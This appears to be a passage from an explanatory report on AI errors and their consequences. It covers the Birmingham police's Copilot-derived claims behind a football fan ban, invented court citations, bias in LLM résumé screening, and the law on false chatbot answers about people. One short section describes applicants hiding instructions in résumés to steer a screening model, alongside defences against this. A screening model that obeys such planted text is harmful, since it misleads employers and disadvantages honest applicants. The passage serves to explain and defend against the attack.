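### Football supporters in Birmingham

In October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham's city council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in the city. The group acted largely on the advice of West Midlands Police, who had relied on an account of disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

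In a January 2026 letter to the Home Secretary, Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in a document that the police had given the safety advisory group. The best known is a reference to a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee from the force traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

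A later parliamentary inquiry report, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, as the invented match had. But people introduced errors too, as the table shows.

| Claim by the police | What Cooke found | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi Tel Aviv played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Copilot |
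| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Possibly Copilot, since an earlier police letter that drew partly on an AI search had a similar claim |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave 1,200 for Amsterdam and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris | A "professional assumption", according to the chief constable |
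| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles | Unclear |

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group made that decision on 16 October and the match first appeared in the document for the 24 October meeting that reconsidered it. The AI-derived claims about Amsterdam came earlier, in a police letter of 10 October. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the false claims would have been in the commanders' minds. We can't tell whether the group would have allowed the supporters to attend if nobody had used Copilot, because the police also had real intelligence about protests and threats to the visiting fans.

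Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. Officers had come to see the supporters as the main danger, and the false claims fitted that view. Some material in the document had also not gone through the force's intelligence unit, whose job includes checking such claims.

The police took several weeks to establish where the match had come from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee in December that it came from "social media scraping". In January he told the committee that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI, then corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that his officers had not told him about Copilot, but criticised him for failing to find out. Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that Guildford retired in January after the Home Secretary said she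 had no confidence in him.

In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a member of staff. According to IOPC (2026), the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

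### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it wrongly answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also dismissed the passenger's claim, but because it was filed too late, not because of the invented decisions.

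The English High Court dealt with a similar filing in June 2025, in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. The claimant's side had cited 45 cases, of which 18 did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it. The court referred the solicitor to his professional regulator.

Courts are unusually good at exposing such errors because the opposing side has a reason to check every citation and databases to check them in. In Birmingham, a newspaper asked the Dutch police about the force's claims. No opposing lawyer or journalist checks a rejected job applicant's file, which may be why official findings describe courts and police more often than recruiters. Researchers study how AI tools treat applicants by running experiments with résumés.

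### The same applicant in a different place

An employer can ask a model to score one résumé, choose between two, or pick the best from a list. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested these methods with four language models. All four chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second.

Suppose a model picks the stronger applicant 95% of the time when that applicant is listed second and 80% of the time when they are listed first (invented figures). Of every 100 stronger applicants listed first, at least 15 lose only because they were listed first. The employer would not notice this from the results, since each decision comes with a plausible reason.

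In longer lists, entries near the start tend to have the advantage instead. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models were better at finding the résumé that matched a job when it was near the start of the list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found a similar pattern with lists of possible answers. The longer the list, the more the models favoured options near the beginning, although the right answers were spread evenly. A test with reversed labels suggested that this was due more to the order of the options than to a preference for particular labels.

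An employer therefore can't correct for position with one fixed rule. With two applicants, it can run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. With a long list, it can shuffle the applicants several times and average the results. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation* instead makes use of the model's bias toward early positions. It first ranks résumés by how similar their wording is to the job advertisement, which puts likely matches near the front. But a good applicant who describes their work in unusual words would start further back, and the model's bias would then also count against them.

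Scoring each résumé separately avoids the problem of order. In *Can AI Judge You?*, scoring also responded more than the other methods when the researchers added or removed qualifications. But the same score meant different things in different models. If an employer interviews everyone above 75 and then switches models, or its supplier switches models without telling the employer, different people will pass. A model could also change an applicant's score without changing its recommendation on whether to shortlist them. The study recommends testing a tool on the employer's own jobs before relying on it.

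### The same qualifications in different words

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether models respond to a résumé's content or its presentation. They invented candidates at several levels of competence for particular occupations and made several versions of each candidate's résumé, varying the wording, structure, polish and how cleanly software had extracted the text from the document. An automatic check removed any version that changed the candidate's qualifications.

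In tests of open models in six set-ups, being good at identifying stronger candidates did not make a model's decisions stable. Several models got better at identifying stronger candidates when the request used the chat format they had been trained on, but they still changed their decisions when only the presentation changed. An employer who tests a tool only on clearly strong and clearly weak résumés could miss this instability, because most people near the cut-off fall between the two.

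Summaries can add further instability. Some hiring tools have one model summarise a résumé before another model or a recruiter judges it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied this with copies of the same résumé under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. In one part, Gemma wrote a four-sentence summary of each copy, ending with an evaluation of the candidate. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then each rated the candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10.

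When the judges read the résumés themselves, the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight scores averaged 0.53 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.35 with Gemma. When they read only the evaluative sentence, the gap roughly doubled, and gaps of two points or more became about three times as common. When they read the full summary, the results fell in between. Most copies still got nearly the same score, but a few résumés had large differences that the average doesn't show.

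The study also measured demographic bias and found that scores based on the full résumé differed systematically by race. Scores based on the evaluative sentence varied more but showed no such pattern. An auditor who compared only the average scores of racial groups would have judged the evaluative sentence the better basis for a decision, even though it made an individual's score less predictable.

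Some of that variation may come from random sampling rather than the names. An employer can measure this randomness by submitting the same file several times. If the scores range from 6 to 8 and the cut-off is 7, whether that applicant passes depends partly on chance.

### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with the help of a language model, and the employer may use the same model to read them. To test the effect of this, Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in common use and had several models write a new version of each opening summary. The rest of the résumé stayed the same. They then gave a model two summaries for the same candidate, in random order, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

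The bias is the probability that the model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the other. A bias of 82% means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the other 9%. With controls for features of the text such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had biases of 67% to 82% against summaries written by people. Two smaller models had biases of 28% and 12%, and the smallest had none.

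The results were less consistent when the other summary also came from a model. In this table, which does not control for quality, a positive figure means the judge preferred its own summary.

| Judge | Writer of the other summary | Bias towards its own (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | +69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | +45 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 |
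| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7 |

All three judges preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries. A shared ranking of DeepSeek-V3 first, GPT-4o second and Llama last would explain the direction of every result except Llama's tiny preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's. It would not explain the sizes, because DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to Llama's far more strongly than Llama preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. The models probably share a preference for a certain style and also favor their own writing to some extent. The distinction between the two makes little difference to a person who writes without help.

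Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. For example, if 10% of those who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

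The effect could be smaller in practice. The judges saw only the summaries, usually a few dozen words long, and a general instruction that named no job. Two summaries of the same career differ almost only in style, whereas real applicants also differ in experience. The models in the study are also older than those employers can buy in late 2026. But employers often have to choose among applicants with very similar careers, and a small preference for one style could then determine whom they pick.

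Telling the models to ignore where a summary came from and judge only its substance reduced their bias against human writing. So did a majority vote that included smaller models with less preference for their own writing. These measures reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, depending on the model.

### Text addressed to the model

Applicants can also try to influence the model directly. A screening tool puts the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé into the same prompt, and the model may treat text in the résumé as instructions. An applicant can therefore add text that asks for a favourable assessment and hide it from human readers.

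Planted web pages exploit the same weakness, but an applicant has an easier task because the screening tool opens every résumé, while a planted page works only if a search finds it. Employers can reduce the risk by giving the model only the text that a person would see on the page, and by having someone read the original files of shortlisted applicants. Neither step stops an applicant from writing something false in the visible text. A model might accept a false qualification in a well-written résumé, just as models accepted false advice in hospital discharge letters.

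### Are people any better?

Human assessors make mistakes too, including many in the documented cases. A manager approved the report about the doll. In Birmingham, an officer threw away his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police, and the figure of 5,000 officers was a human error. Recruiters also respond to presentation. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Wiles and colleagues that help from résumé-writing software increased people's chances of being hired.

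The realistic alternative to an AI tool is often a hurried person. At five minutes each, 1,000 applications take 83 hours to read, so an employer without a tool may skim them or stop after the first 200. A model reads every file to the end. An employer can also measure a model's errors in a way that wouldn't work with a person, because the model can assess the same résumé a hundred times, in any order, without remembering earlier attempts.

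A fair comparison would give people and models the same files, which Xu and colleagues did on a small scale. They recruited 18 people online and showed each of them 30 pairs of summaries, without revealing who had written them. Some pairs contained one summary by a human and one by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B. All three models consistently chose their own summaries, even where people judged the human summary to be better.

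This shows that the models' preference was not just for writing that people also consider better, but it doesn't show that people choose better employees than models do. The participants were not professional recruiters, they judged the quality of a short text, and nobody knew which candidate would have done the job well. Only three people assessed each type of pair, so we also learn little about how often human assessors disagree. Answering the wider question would require files with a known outcome, such as later job performance or a confirmed criminal record, and several assessments of each file by both recruiters and models.

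Even if models and people made mistakes equally often, the consequences could differ. Suppose a candidate with no criminal record applies to ten employers, and each employer's check has a 3% chance of wrongly reporting one. If ten people check independently, the candidate has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once, but almost no chance of being flagged by all ten. If all ten employers use the same tool and it finds the same misleading page every time, the candidate has a 3% chance of being flagged by all of them. The average number of false flags per candidate is 0.3 in both cases, but with the shared tool they all fall on the same 3% of candidates, who may never learn why nobody will hire them.

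An employer could prevent much of this by showing candidates what the tool found before acting on it. The 30 innocent people in the hypothetical check would know that the record wasn't theirs, and most could prove it with a date of birth.

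## What does the law require when an answer about a person is wrong?

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who buys a background report on Joan Hale and means to reject her because of it must first send her a copy. She could then point out that the report describes someone else, a dentist in Leeds. But the Act only covers reports from "consumer reporting agencies", companies that regularly collect or evaluate information about people for others to use. A manager who types Hale's name into a chatbot has probably not bought such a report, in which case the Act gives her no right to see the answer.

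Much of the law that applies to false answers is older than chatbots. Some of it governs the manager's decision, and some governs the answer itself.

### Hiring tools in American law

Consumer reporting agencies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and investigate disputed entries, normally within 30 days. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, arguing that its assessments of them are consumer reports. If the courts agree, people could see and dispute the assessments such software makes of them.

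In an older suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that screening tools from the software company Workday rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that he could pursue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its tools, and in 2025 let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. The suit could make a supplier liable for rejections that its customers sent out. To bring such a claim over a false statement, Hale would have to link it to discrimination.

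California's law of September 2026 on firing decisions made by AI alone concerns people who already have a job.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The regulation gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human review and contest the decision.

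In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision. The same reasoning could apply when a chatbot scores job applicants and recruiters nearly always follow the score, even if a manager writes the rejection letters. This is likely to matter because people rarely check what a chatbot tells them.

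Britain, where Hale lives, kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rule on automated decisions. It allows most of them as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them object and ask for human review. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. The developer must make such a system appropriately accurate, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act sets no maximum error rate. An employer would still need to ask which candidates the developer tested the system on, because the share of flags that are false depends on how many candidates have a record.

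The employer must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it, and tell candidates that it is using the system. A rejected candidate can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

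It is also unclear how far they will reach somebody who uses a general chatbot. An organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties, but the Act doesn't settle whether asking one question about one applicant is enough. The Act currently adds little for the person harmed. LG München I (2026), a ruling by a regional court in Munich, notes that the parts that might already apply offer only a complaint to the supervisory authority, in addition to any existing remedies.

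### Accuracy and correction

The GDPR also applies to the answer itself. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller". Article 5(1)(d) requires it to keep that data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Articles 16 and 17 let people demand correction and, in some circumstances, erasure. The controller normally has a month to respond.

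Hale's case involves two controllers. The charity is responsible for what it keeps in her file and can correct a note there in minutes. The chatbot's developer is responsible for how its system handles her data, but it has no entry about her to correct.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case is the best-known test of these rules. Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this happened, but the reply had his home town and the number of his sons right. He complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime,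 and to consider a fine.

OpenAI's terms warn that output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats the warning as an admission that OpenAI can't meet the accuracy rule. A task force of European data protection authorities had already found in 2024 that such warnings are useful but don't satisfy the rule.

noyb also argued that Norway should handle the case, because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. That argument seems to have failed, since Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the lead. In early 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with no entry after 30 June 2025.

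### What a block on output can do

In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Such a block is a filter outside the model's weights that recognises a name or phrase and stops the reply, without changing the model's probabilities.

Blocking a name can protect somebody quickly, which matters a lot when the false answer accuses them of murder. But a block on "Joan Hale" would also hide true answers about the councillor and everything about the dentist of the same name. A question about "the councillor who chairs the planning committee" might still get past it. And if a developer has released a model's weights for download, the developer's filter has no effect on copies that other people run.

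Changing the weights is harder. The usual method is to delete the text a falsehood came from and retrain the model, but the murders falsely attributed to Holmen probably had no source text. The model seems to have combined real details with an invented crime. Even where a source exists, retraining without it may change little. The fine-tuning that noyb requested could make the right answer more likely, but training on new facts can also disrupt a model's answers about similar names.

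Web search can also correct a false answer. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to web search, but his case had received international coverage by then. A search would find only three short pages about Hale, and the model may not search at all.

Regulators also disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they don't, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said the question must be decided case by case. On Hamburg's view, a reliable block could be close to full compliance. But if the weights do contain Hale's data, the error remains in them after the block.

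### Defamation in the United States

A person can also sue over the damage to their reputation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault in doing so. A private person has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

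Mark Walters, a radio host, lost his defamation case against OpenAI on several of these points. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

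The first ground depended heavily on this particular reader. He knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen its warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. Within 90 minutes he established that the claim was false. The same ground might not apply if the reader were a manager who knew none of this and rejected an applicant over a false answer.

Walters argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if courts instead measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets its own standard.

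Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It sued Google in March 2025 because AI Overviews displayed a claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales. According to the complaint, no such suit existed and none of the linked pages mentioned one. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim, and the company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River, unlike some earlier claimants, appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of financial loss. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. The judge did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone.

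Two suits have since survived attempts to end them early. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his claim over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Starbuck says he sent Google's lawyers two written notices before any of the 22 appeared. Google relied on its disclaimers, as OpenAI had, but Judge Adams would not weigh them without evidence of which users had seen them. Adams also noted that a claimant in Delaware needn't prove that a reader believed the statement.

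Starbuck needed little to get this ruling, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether success is possible. Part of his evidence is that Google's AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot normally can't count how many people received its earlier answers, so that number may be a hallucination too. To win, Starbuck will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice.

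In the other suit, in federal court in Illinois, former FBI operative James Keene says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, probably because accounts of his work also describe the convicted man he informed on. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in an amended complaint of 14 October, Keene alleges that false statements continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them. According to Mealey's (2026), Google has argued in an Illinois case, apparently this one, that because of its disclaimers, ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact.

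Google's motion against Starbuck did not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the law covers text that a company's own model generates.

### German rulings on AI Overviews

The Munich court ruled against Google on a similar question in May 2026. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a company name with the German word for "scam". Two publishers found that this search produced an AI Overview linking them to subscription traps and other dishonest practices, because it had mixed them up with unrelated firms.

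German law treats somebody who makes a statement more strictly than somebody who only helps others find it. Courts had long put ordinary search engines in the second group (Vetrugno, 2026). Google argued that it belonged there too and had to act only once it knew of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the AI overview was a newly worded combination of selected material and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court treated the text as Google's own statement, so the EU's protections for hosts and search engines did not apply.

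The court also rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Connor reports for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal.

The German and Georgia rulings differ less than they seem to, because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers sought an injunction, which doesn't depend on fault in German law. Google's efforts to prevent errors therefore couldn't defeat the publishers' claim. The interim ruling awarded them no compensation.

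Days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case. It declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. In its comparison *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. That argument is weakest where a summary contains something that no website published, as in the Munich case.

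### Who should bear the cost?

The duties described so far fall on different people:

| Who | Duties about the answer | Duties about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model or tool | Reasonable steps towards accuracy, and a response to requests for correction (GDPR); possible liability for defamation | For hiring tools in the EU from December 2027, stated accuracy, instructions and a design that allows oversight |
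| Organisation that uses the answer | Accurate files, and correction when somebody objects (GDPR) | Limits on automated decisions; in the US, a copy of any consumer report before rejection; in the EU from December 2027, trained oversight and notice to candidates |
| Person who signs | Professional rules, such as a lawyer's duty to check citations | Mostly the employer's own rules; courts and regulators can discipline some professionals directly |

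AEI, an American think tank, points out that under OpenAI's terms the user "must evaluate Output for accuracy". This makes some sense for a decision about one person, because the employer knows what is at stake and can ask the candidate. In the hypothetical check of 1,000 people, reviewing each of the 39 flags for ten minutes would take only six and a half hours.

The argument is much weaker for an overview that thousands of people see. Each of Wolf River's customers would have had to investigate the same false claim, while Google could have corrected it once. Wolf River also never agreed to any terms. In Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025), Wolf River's side argues that no company should release tools that spread false information without oversight or consequences.

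Making developers pay for every error would also cause problems. The Georgia court thought this could make a product like ChatGPT impossible to operate, and Grünecker's lawyers expect companies to suppress too much. A developer could avoid most claims by declining all questions about private people, but that would also remove the correct answers.

One possible compromise is to hold developers responsible for false statements only after they have been notified of them. A developer can't check every sentence in advance, but it can compare a disputed sentence with its sources once somebody complains. Starbuck and Keene both rely on having warned Google, and Grünecker suggests that what the Munich court expects a company to check after a complaint may matter more than the court's view of whose words the disputed statements were.

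This would help Hale only if she knew about the answer. In Britain, as in the EU, she has the right to ask the charity for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. That copy should include the chatbot's reply if the manager saved it, but otherwise the charity may have nothing to show her.
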